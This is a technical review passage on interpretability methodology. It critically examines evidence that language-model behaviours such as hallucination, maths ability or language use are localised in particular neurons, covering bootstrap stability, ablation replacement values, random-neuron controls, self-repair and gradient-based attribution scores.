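### Five diagnostics

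In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) proposed five checks for claims that a behaviour depends on a few particular neurons, and applied them to H-neurons.

| Diagnostic | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated partners | For each selected neuron, find the unselected neuron with the most similar activations | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 |
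| Bootstrap stability | Repeat the selection on at least five resampled training sets | Mean Jaccard overlap below 0.7 |
| L1 against L2 | Refit the classifier with a ridge (L2) penalty and take the same number of top neurons | The two lists share less than 50% of their neurons |
| Random-neuron control | Suppress or amplify the selected neurons, then do the same with random neurons from the same layers, in the same numbers | No numerical threshold |
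| Overlap across datasets and models | Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Mean Jaccard overlap at or near zero |

To make a bootstrap sample, the researcher draws examples at random with replacement from the original dataset until the sample is the same size as the dataset. Some of the original examples appear several times, and about 37% of them don't appear at all. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled limits.

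They tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, on TriviaQA, the biomedical dataset BioASQ and NQ-Open, a collection of questions from web searches. Their selection procedure resembles the original one, but they count any response containing an explicit refusal as incorrect. They therefore label a question as a hallucination if the model answers "I don't know" ten times, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded such cases.

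In Gemma, the classifiers detected these "hallucinations" with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues conclude that their results exceeded the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ. However, they compare the AUROC's distance from 0.5 with the original difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons, and these are on different scales. On TriviaQA, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 71.2%, lower than the 76.9% accuracy that Gao and colleagues reported for the same model on a balanced test set.

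The first three diagnostics gave these results for Gemma:

| Dataset | Selected neurons | With a correlated partner | Bootstrap Jaccard | Shared by L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

All three datasets fail all three checks. Across them, 19 of the 22 selected neurons have a close substitute by the 0.7 criterion. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because by the formula for the largest chance correlation, one of 348,160 unrelated neurons would reach 0.7 only if the selected neuron had about 40 examples or fewer.

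But a correlation of 0.7 is a loose standard for a substitute, because the two neurons share only about half of their variance. If one neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.7 with its partner, the partner's correlation with the label could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. A more direct test would be to remove the selected neurons and train a new classifier on the rest. If its accuracy stayed the same, the substitutes would be good enough, at least for prediction.

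The bootstrap threshold is strict for such short lists. Two lists of four neurons that share three have a Jaccard overlap of 3/5 = 0.6, so only identical lists would pass. Lists of ten that share eight also fail, with 8/12 = 0.67. An overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of equal size share about 64% of their neurons. That is far more than chance would produce, but about a third of the list changes from one sample to the next.

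Whether that overlap counts as stable depends on the claim. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, retrained H-neuron classifiers for five models with five random seeds and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467, almost the same as in Gemma on TriviaQA. They interpreted this as confirming that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, while Cavus and colleagues cited similar values when warning against attributing hallucinations to particular neurons. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a real signal can be present in many more neurons than the classifier selects.

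### The random-neuron control

For the fourth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero and measured how many of 500 questions the model answered correctly. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

| | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Random neurons, same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

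They conclude that suppressing H-neurons has a statistically significant effect that random neurons don't reproduce. But the test they report compares suppression with no change. It is McNemar's test, which counts the questions that go from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c) and computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A large value shows that suppression made answers worse more often than better, or the reverse. It doesn't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. To show that, one would have to use the test to compare the answers given with the selected neurons suppressed to those given with the random neurons suppressed.

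On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Random neurons thus produced more than half of the effect, and the one-point difference is five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Because random neurons changed accuracy by twice as much, an effect of this size is weak evidence that the selected neurons are special.

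Accuracy is also an indirect measure of hallucination. Since refusals count as incorrect, a model that declined to answer instead of making something up would not become more accurate. A fall in accuracy could reflect general damage, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the model's other abilities. Vaddi and Vaddi measured the hallucination rate instead and found that zeroing H-neurons in three models changed it by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant.

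### Overlap across datasets and models

Gemma's lists of selected neurons for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one neuron, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none, so no neuron was in all three. Three neurons from Gemma's TriviaQA list were also in MedGemma's BioASQ list. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was in Gemma's BioASQ list too.

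Cavus and colleagues calculated how likely such overlaps would be if each list were a random draw from all 348,160 neurons. By this standard, even one shared neuron is significant, with p = 0.0001. But the lasso isn't equally likely to select every neuron. If it tended to select from the same 100 neurons with unusually variable activations, whatever the label, lists of ten and eight would share 0.8 neurons on average. A better baseline would be the overlap with neurons selected for an unrelated label, such as whether a question is about sport.

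The classifiers transferred better than expected from the overlap between the neuron lists. The NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the NQ-Open and BioASQ selections shared no neurons. So two separate sets of neurons can both predict false answers to biomedical questions. This is the best evidence in the study that the selected neurons aren't unique, and it doesn't depend on any threshold.

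Vaddi and Vaddi found much less transfer between six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding vulnerabilities in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they came from different ones. For Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on the code questions had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so it tended to rank right answers as more likely to be hallucinations than wrong ones.

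They conclude that models have different hallucination mechanisms for different domains. A simpler explanation is that the "hallucination" label means different things in different domains. In the finance task, the model judges the sentiment of a sentence, and any ordinary classification error counts as a hallucination. There is no reason to expect the neurons that predict such errors to also predict invented facts. The three datasets in the other study all contain factual questions with short answers, which may be why transfer worked better there.

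### Stable neurons for a whole dataset

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made stability their main argument for locating abilities in particular neurons. They first asked whether single facts have a location, using 1,000 facts that GPT-4o reworded four times each. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" became "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". They argued that a method that finds where the model stores a fact should find the same place for every wording.

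In GPT-J, the methods mostly selected different components for different wordings of the same fact. A method that selects about 15 neurons per fact had an average overlap of 37.3% between wordings. The average was 32.7% for a method that selects three whole layers and 7.2% for one that selects a circuit. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4% of the facts, but zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6%.

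The evidence supports the conclusion that these three methods don't localise individual facts reliably. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that individual facts can't be localised. But rewording a fact also changes the grammar and the position of the words, and the scores may pick up the neurons that process those.

They then looked for neurons common to a whole dataset. For each neuron, they multiplied the activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability, averaged over steps as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. They averaged this score over all examples and kept the neurons whose scores were furthest from the mean. To test stability, they split each dataset in two and repeated the selection on each part. For GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the two selections in Llama2-7B shared 96.42% of their neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 93.08%). The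 selected neurons made up only 0.14% of the total. Overlaps for the other datasets and models were between 84% and 98%.

The contrast between 37% and 96% looks like strong evidence that abilities have a location and facts don't. But the first figure compares scores from single sentences, and the second compares averages over hundreds of examples. Averaging makes almost any score more stable. If the scores from two single examples have a correlation of r across neurons, the correlation between two averages over n examples each is, by the Spearman–Brown formula,

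rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Huang and colleagues used 1,600 GSM8K problems, or 800 in each half if the halves were equal. Even if r were only 0.1, the correlation between the averages would be 80/80.9 ≈ 0.99. What remains after averaging may partly reflect mathematical ability, but it may also reflect the format of the problems or neurons that score high on any text. One could check by splitting a random mixture of unrelated texts in two and measuring the overlap. If it were also about 96%, the overlap on GSM8K would not be evidence that the neurons have anything to do with mathematics.

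The overlaps between datasets help to separate these possibilities:

| Neurons selected on | GSM8K (maths) | Meta Math (maths) | Emotion (sentiment) | IMDB (sentiment) | Code25K (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96% | 92% | 40% | 42% | 15% |
| Emotion | 40% | 41% | 98% | 43% | 13% |
| Code25K | 15% | 15% | 13% | 13% | 90% |

The selections depend on the dataset. The neurons selected on the two maths datasets overlap by 92%, but many Meta Math problems are reworded GSM8K problems, so this is a weak test of a general ability. The two sentiment datasets are more independent, and their overlap is only 43%, hardly more than either has with GSM8K. If the method found neurons for sentiment analysis, one would expect the sentiment datasets to overlap much more with each other than with GSM8K.

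Zeroing experiments also suggest that many of the neurons selected on GSM8K do something more general than mathematics. When Huang and colleagues zeroed these neurons in Llama2-7B, accuracy fell by 16 points on Emotion and 37 points on IMDB. Zeroing the neurons selected on Emotion lowered accuracy by almost as much, 14 and 36 points. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was already 0% before any neurons were zeroed, so the experiment provides no evidence that the GSM8K neurons are necessary for mathematics.

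Huang and colleagues also trained only the selected neurons. After one pass through the data, Llama2-7B solved 24.5% of the GSM8K problems, but it solved none when they trained the same number of random neurons. When they trained more neurons for five passes, the difference nearly disappeared (25.8% against 24.3%). Training the selected neurons evidently improves the model faster, but training changes what neurons do, so this doesn't show what they did before.

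### What stability can establish

A larger sample alone often makes a ranking more stable. An appendix to *RACE* compares a ranking of Qwen3-4B's neurons on 378 programming problems with rankings on smaller parts of that set. The top 1% of feed-forward neurons from ten problems had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 with the top 1% from the full set, and the overlap rose to 0.82 with 100 problems. Some of this increase is inevitable because the smaller samples are part of the full set. More data reduces the effect of chance, but a neuron that responds to a misleading cue will stay near the top if the added examples also contain that cue.

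Researchers can also tune a method for stability. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* used the lasso to select hidden-state coordinates, with the sample size and penalty strength chosen to make the selections as stable as possible. The selections had average Jaccard overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76, higher than most of those for H-neurons. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because any two of the study's training sets shared about three quarters or more of their examples, and two bootstrap samples share less.

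In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, a classifier that used all 9,216 coordinates did nearly as well without those stable coordinates. Replacing them with their average values lowered its accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found that ranking by average activation is almost perfectly stable but causally wrong, so stability doesn't guarantee that a ranking reflects causal importance.

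A method can also fail the bootstrap test even when every neuron it selects is one the network uses. Suppose a method must select one neuron from the toy network in which A and B both contribute to the output, and it selects each of them half of the time. Two runs will agree only half of the time, so the average Jaccard overlap is 0.5, which fails the test.

We can distinguish redundancy from noise by grouping neurons with similar activations, then checking whether the method selects from the same groups each time. In the toy network, A and B would form one group, and the overlap would be 1. If the method selects different neurons from the same groups, it has found a reproducible signal carried by several interchangeable neurons, so the claim that the selected neurons are unique is false. If the groups change as well, the selection may be mostly luck. Comparing neurons or groups doesn't show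 whether the model uses the signal, because a group can be just as stable when the model doesn't use it.

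## Silencing or altering the selected neurons

Scores, probes and overlaps all use unmodified activations. To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the output. The result depends on the replacement value and on what they compare the damage with.

### Five ways to change an activation

Changing a neuron's activation from a to c changes the layer's output by (c − a)Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, so a larger gap between a and c disturbs the model more. The table gives the average squared distance between a and c for a neuron whose activations have mean μ and variance σ².

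| Change | New activation | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise of variance s² | a + noise | s² |
| Zeroing | 0 | σ² + μ² |
| Replacing with the average | μ | σ² |
| Replacing with the value from another, random input | a′ | 2σ² |
| Scaling by a factor r | ra | (r − 1)²(σ² + μ²) |

Each change assumes something about the neuron's normal state. Zeroing treats 0 as "off". If the activation is usually around 5, zeroing also removes a constant contribution that later layers may rely on, so the damage may have little to do with the skill. Replacing the activation with its average keeps the constant part and removes only the variation between inputs, but the neuron may never take that average value. For example, a neuron that is always at 0 or 10 could have an average of 5.

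Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another input keeps the activation realistic, but also brings in information about that input. This is useful if the two inputs differ only in the skill. If they differ in many ways, it is hard to tell which difference caused the effect. Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is 0. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to every neuron, as in the 2022 test, is suitable only if all neurons vary on a similar scale. A standard deviation of 0.1 is large for a neuron that varies by 0.05 but small for one that varies by 2.

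Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared several replacement values, including the "peak", the neuron's most common value. They argue that ablation does harm both by removing information and by putting later layers in states that rarely occur. Their neurons are coordinates inside the attention module. When they replaced the values of a randomly chosen half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, the model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with the peak, 50% with the average and 48% with zero. It fell to between 18% and 27% with values from random text.

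The first three values gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Activations of feed-forward neurons are not necessarily centred on zero. No value always did the least harm. With 90% of the neurons replaced in RoBERTa, setting them to zero did less harm than setting them to the peak.

### When zeroing does almost nothing

The replacement value mattered far more in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers looked for neurons whose activations on one language overlap little with their activations on six others. They use "activation" to mean only the SiLU factor of a gated neuron, before the layer multiplies it by the other factor.

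In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found 188 such neurons for English. Zeroing them raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 0.011, which they regard as no detectable damage. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the other six languages raised the loss by 1.466, making the correct token about 4.3 times less probable on average (e^1.466 ≈ 4.3).

This is because 70% of these neurons have a negative average activation on English text. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a negative average is always close to zero, and setting the neuron to zero barely changes its activation. Across all 188 neurons, the average was 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. In the three models tested, 63% to 72% of English neurons had a negative average, compared with 0% to 9% of neurons for the other languages.

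One neuron can give opposite results, as in this invented example. Suppose the neuron's activation a is −0.1 on a typical English token and averages 0.7 in other languages, and the log-odds of the right English word are 2 − 3a. The loss is the negative logarithm of that word's probability.

| Change | a | Log-odds | Probability | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the English average | −0.1 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0 |
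| Zeroing | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| Other-language average | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.48 | +0.65 |
| Doubling | −0.2 | 2.6 | 0.93 | −0.02 |

Someone who only zeroed this neuron would conclude that it hardly matters for English, while someone who set it to its other-language average would conclude that it matters a great deal. Both would be partly right, because English text doesn't need the neuron's contribution, but a high value makes English words less likely.

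Another experiment in the study fits this reading. The researchers tried to switch the model's output from English to another language by changing the neurons of both languages. This worked 75% of the time on average when they changed the English neurons with negative averages, and 15% of the time when they changed those with positive averages.

However, this explanation doesn't cover the French and Spanish results. For these neurons, the average over the other languages is almost zero (−0.03 for French and −0.01 for Spanish), so setting them to zero or to that average should do similar damage. But zeroing raised the loss by 0.297 for French and 0.165 for Spanish, while using the average raised it by 1.208 and 1.843. A few neurons with unusual averages may be responsible, and changing only those would test this.

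The replacement value can change which selection method looks better. An older method, which counts how often activations are positive, selected 827 Japanese neurons in SmolLM3-3B, and the new one selected 235. Zeroing the older method's neurons did more damage than zeroing the new method's (0.981 against 0.409), but the new method's neurons did more damage when set to the other-language average (2.106 against 0.928). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the dataset average as different doses of one intervention. On that view, a study should report the effects of several replacement values, because no single value amounts to switching the neuron off.

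### What to compare the damage with

Changing any set of neurons may do some damage, so the usual control is to make the same change to random neurons. One random set isn't enough, because some sets do much more harm than others. The p-value formula for shuffled metrics also works here, with random sets in place of shuffles, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones, as they did in the H-neuron study.

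The size of the change can differ too. The language neurons were chosen because their activations vary widely between languages, so replacing one language's values with another's changes them a lot. The researchers therefore shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by an average of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. The control is strong but imperfect, because equal shifts in standard deviations can still change the layer's output by different amounts.

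A stricter comparison zeroes neurons that the method left out but that correlate strongly with the selected ones. In the toy network where only A contributes to the output, zeroing A removes the label information and zeroing its copy B changes nothing, which shows that A has a role B lacks. If zeroing the correlated neurons did as much damage as zeroing the selected ones, the selected set would not be unique. Zeroing random neurons can't test this, because few of them carry the signal.

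It also matters whether the damage is limited to the target skill. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, checked this for attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module. They gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. Then they zeroed each head and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer's first token. They kept only heads whose drop was larger than the average drop on three other kinds of question: what category the website belongs to, what "IP" stands for, and a sum such as 67 + 14. The first two kinds keep the record in the prompt, which helps to exclude heads that respond to the record itself.

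Within the remaining heads, Kadir and colleagues zeroed output coordinates, which they call neurons, one at a time. They selected the neuron with the largest effect and trained a classifier to identify retrieval questions from its activation. In four models, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.969 and 1.000, while random neurons averaged 0.65 to 0.75. In Qwen3-8B, the selected neuron reached only 0.665, while 20 random neurons from anywhere in the candidate heads averaged 0.728, with a standard deviation of 0.179. The whole head still reached 1.000.

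Kadir and colleagues conclude that no single neuron is responsible in Qwen3-8B. But they ranked neurons by how much damage zeroing them caused, then compared them by how well they predict the type of question. A neuron can matter to the answer without predicting the question type well. To test whether the top-ranked neuron matters more than a random one, they would need to compare the drops in log-probability from zeroing each.

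### Neurons that every task needs

Some neurons are so important to the whole model that removing them would harm almost any skill. Ji, Chen and colleagues call these "keystone neurons" in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (ICML, 2026). They use "neuron" to mean a row or column of any weight matrix in the attention or feed-forward modules.

They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a maths problem in Chinese. In each matrix, they selected the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then zeroed a growing share of the top-ranked neurons until performance collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 90 neurons, or 0.007% of the total.

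| | General knowledge | Hard maths | Multilingual maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, intact | 71% | 50% | 79% | 53% |
| Keystone neurons zeroed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random neurons zeroed | 71% | 49% | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, intact | 82% | 94% | 84% | 67% |
| Keystone neurons zeroed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random neurons zeroed | 82% | 64% | 86% | 65% |

The collapse doesn't depend on setting the activations to zero. In Llama, replacing them with their average over a response, or with their value at the first generated token, also reduced all four scores to 0. In two Qwen2.5 models, moderately scaling the keystone neurons' outputs up or down caused steep losses.

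These zeros on the general-knowledge test suggest that the models stopped producing usable answers, not that they lost all their knowledge. The test is multiple choice, so guessing would give about 25%. Qwen3-8B could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 (lower is better).

If a search for maths neurons happened to include Llama's 90 keystone neurons, zeroing the selected neurons would reduce the maths score to 0. Zeroing random neurons would do almost nothing, even if they came from the same kinds of matrices. The result would look convincing until someone tested another skill and found that it was damaged too.

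The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B lowered its score on hard maths problems by 30 points and its scores on the other tests by at most 2 points. Without a random control, these neurons would have looked like maths neurons. Hard problems may be more vulnerable because they need long chains of reasoning, in which a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error. Experiments therefore need both specificity tests and random controls.

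Replacing the language neurons' activations in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on a reading-comprehension test by an average of 4.9 points in the target language and left accuracy in the other languages essentially unchanged.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

A neuron can also impair a skill, in which case silencing it should improve performance. Li and colleagues tested this with the "good" and "bad" neurons they had identified from gradients. To degrade performance, they zeroed good neurons and doubled the activations of bad ones. To improve it, they did the reverse.

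They used five examples per task to find the neurons and 100 other questions to test them. The tasks were recognising types of names, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. Each intervention changed 100 neurons, or 0.02% to 0.03% of all feed-forward neurons. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, averaged over the four tasks. "Shared" neurons are those that the method selected for more than one task.

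| | Llama 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading, good neurons only | −42% | −46% | −23% |
| Degrading, bad neurons only | −45% | −29% | −26% |
| Degrading, best mix | −51% | −54% | −33% |
| Degrading, shared neurons | −39% | −53% | −15% |
| Improving, best mix | +17% | +23% | +9% |

In the experiment that aimed to improve accuracy, altering random neurons raised it by 0.7% at most. The gains from altering the selected neurons are the most interesting result, because general damage to a model rarely makes it better at a task. These gains are good evidence that the model uses at least some of the selected neurons.

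Li and colleagues also conclude that good and bad neurons interact, since changing both works better than changing either alone. Their design doesn't support this, because they tried mixes from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported the best one, which could hardly do worse than either extreme.

The shared neurons also make it less clear how specific the effects are. In Baichuan, changing 100 shared neurons did nearly as much damage as changing the neurons selected for each task. All four tasks were multiple choice, so these neurons may help the model choose a letter and have little to do with the tasks themselves. When Li and colleagues excluded the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected the task the method had selected them for.

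Some of the damage also goes beyond the loss of a skill. The degrading intervention lowered Llama 2-7B's accuracy on the sentiment questions from 56% to about 18%, a relative drop of 67%. A model that could no longer judge sentiment would guess and get about 25% right, so the intervention seems to push the model away from the right answer.

Whether a neuron is "good" or "bad" also depends on the task. In Llama 2-7B, changing neurons to improve commonsense reasoning made the model worse at judging sentiment, and vice versa. So a neuron that hinders one task may help with another.

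### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also make a part of the model look less important than it is, as the backup components in GPT-2 showed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer while a model recalled facts increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads on general text. The compensation was spread over many later layers, but was incomplete and noisy.

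Part of the compensation comes from "erasure" neurons, which counteract what earlier parts of the model have written. Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the right answer's score and erasure neurons respond by subtracting 1.5. If researchers remove the head, the erasure neurons stop subtracting 1.5, so the score falls by only 2.5.

According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, earlier work attributes another part to layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size. For example, let the hidden state be (3, 4), where the first number is the evidence for the right answer. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the evidence 3/5 = 0.60. If researchers remove a component that contributed (1, 2), the state becomes (2, 2) and the rescaled evidence rises to 2/√8 ≈ 0.71, even though the evidence before rescaling fell from 3 to 2.

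Compensation mainly makes negative results less reliable. If removing a neuron does specific harm, compensation can't account for that harm, but it may make the neuron's contribution look smaller than it is. *The Hydra Effect* also warns that a ranking by total damage doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works.

One remedy is to remove parts together. Kadir and colleagues ran a second search that switched off heads one at a time, leaving the earlier ones off and each time choosing the head whose removal caused the largest further drop. This can reveal a backup that does nothing until the main head is gone. The heads it found overlapped only partly with those from the first search (a Jaccard overlap of 0.12 to 0.20), but removing them did as much damage. Even this search can miss two heads that substitute perfectly for each other, because removing either one alone has no effect.

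### Changing a behaviour without finding its source

Researchers can't conclude that a skill is located in the selected neurons just because altering them changes the behaviour as intended. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed why early on in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, and located each one by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a university, so that the model no longer produces the fact. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

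They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in the layers that tracing identified. In layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

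Average edit success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which could make the test uninformative. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Success was less uniform in those tests, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing can still be correct, because it measures which layers carry a fact when the model recalls it, whereas editing measures where a change can alter the answer. The experiments concern whole layers, but the same distinction applies to neurons.

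In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as adapting the entire model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

Keystone neurons are another example. When Ji and colleagues trained only the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's keystone neurons on maths problems, the model's score on hard maths rose from 49.6% to 51.2%, whereas training all the weights lowered it to 31.4%. In a separate run, training the same neurons to recognise unsafe text raised accuracy from 71% to 83%. These 90 neurons probably don't store both skills. More likely, so much of the model's computation passes through them that small changes to them can improve many tasks.

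The objection is strongest for optimised edits, because optimisation can add new information to the model. Zeroing a neuron, or fixing it at its average, adds no information about the right answer, so damage specific to the skill is better evidence that the model was using the neuron. Copying in an activation from another input does add information. If the copied activation changes the answer, later layers can respond to the neuron, but they may not normally get the information from it.

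## Comparing attribution scores with the measured effects of removal

Intervention experiments usually test the neurons that a score has selected, but researchers can also test the score itself by removing or shifting many neurons and checking whether the score predicted the effects. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls interventions the "gold standard" for locating behaviours but notes that they take a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so zeroing each one separately on 100 prompts would take almost 46 million runs. A single backward pass gives the gradients of all neurons for one prompt. Gradient-based scores therefore take far less computation, but they are a useful substitute only if they agree with the effects measured in interventions.

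### The scores

Let F be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and aᵢ the activation of neuron i. The simplest gradient score, aᵢ · ∂F/∂aᵢ, is the estimate of zeroing's effect that Shilov and colleagues used, but with its sign. Attribution patching, which *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses, estimates the effect of replacing aᵢ with its value a′ᵢ on another input:

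(a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂F/∂aᵢ

A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to the difference.

Both scores use the slope at a single point, so they fail where the output has levelled off, as in the toy network whose later layers cap the evidence. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. With a baseline of zero, the score is

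IGᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

where α scales all the activations together from zero to their full values. Suppose neurons A and B in the capped network both have activation 1, and the output is their sum or 1, whichever is smaller. Along the path the sum is 2α, so the slope is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. Each neuron gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the total change in output between the baseline and the actual activations. IG always has this property, known as completeness.

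But removing A alone changes nothing, because B still reaches the cap. A's score of 0.5 is its share of the effect of changing both neurons together. If only A moved along the path while B stayed at 1, A's score would be 0, which equals the effect of zeroing A. Anyone comparing IG with ablations therefore needs to know which neurons moved along the path.

According to *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), researchers extended IG from a network's inputs to its internal neurons in 2019, and to the feed-forward neurons of language models in 2022. Huang and colleagues' score for whole datasets has the same form.

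Attribution scores also depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct because each compares the inputs with a different baseline.

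Averaging gradients over a path, as integrated gradients (IG) does, helps on some tasks and hardly matters on others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks attention heads and whole feed-forward modules, then measures how well a model performs with only the top-ranked parts. On four subject–verb agreement tasks, IG and the simple gradient score came within 0.04 of each other. On four arithmetic tasks, IG reached 0.91 to 1.20, while the simple score reached only 0.14.

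Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance R among the units that feed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to unit j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. If a unit with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. If it receives 3 and −2.9, the denominator, which is their sum, is only 0.1, and the shares become 60 and −58. Some versions add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

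Three cheaper scores don't consider the model's output at all. For row i of a weight matrix W, they are:

- Weight magnitude: the average of |Wᵢⱼ| over j. It needs no data.
- Wanda, adapted to rows: Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| · RMS(xⱼ), where RMS(xⱼ) is the root mean square of input j over a sample of text.
- Mean activation: the average of |hᵢ| over a sample of text, where hᵢ is the row's output.

With any of them, the toy network's idle neuron B could score as high as neuron A.

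### One neuron and one answer

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (ACL 2025) compares several scores with measured effects. For each of seven models, the researchers used 1,000 factual prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan. They shifted a neuron's activation by −10 to 10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct token each time. This takes 100 runs for one neuron on one prompt, so they tested a random sample of neurons.

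The right word's probability changed almost in proportion to the shift in a neuron's activation. A neuron counts as linear if the two have a correlation of at least 0.95 in absolute value for shifts of up to 2. In six models, 92% to 97% of the sampled neurons were linear, but in Qwen2.5-7B only 65% were. Raising the activation increased the right word's probability for about half of the neurons and decreased it for the other half.

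The slope of the line is the neuron empirical gradient. To estimate it without 100 runs, the researchers propose NeurGrad, which multiplies the ordinary gradient of the probability p by the sign of the activation:

NeurGrad = (∂p/∂a) · sign(a)

The table shows how each score correlates with the measured slopes.

| Model | Plain gradient | IG | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
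| BERT-large | −0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.03 | not run | 1.00 |

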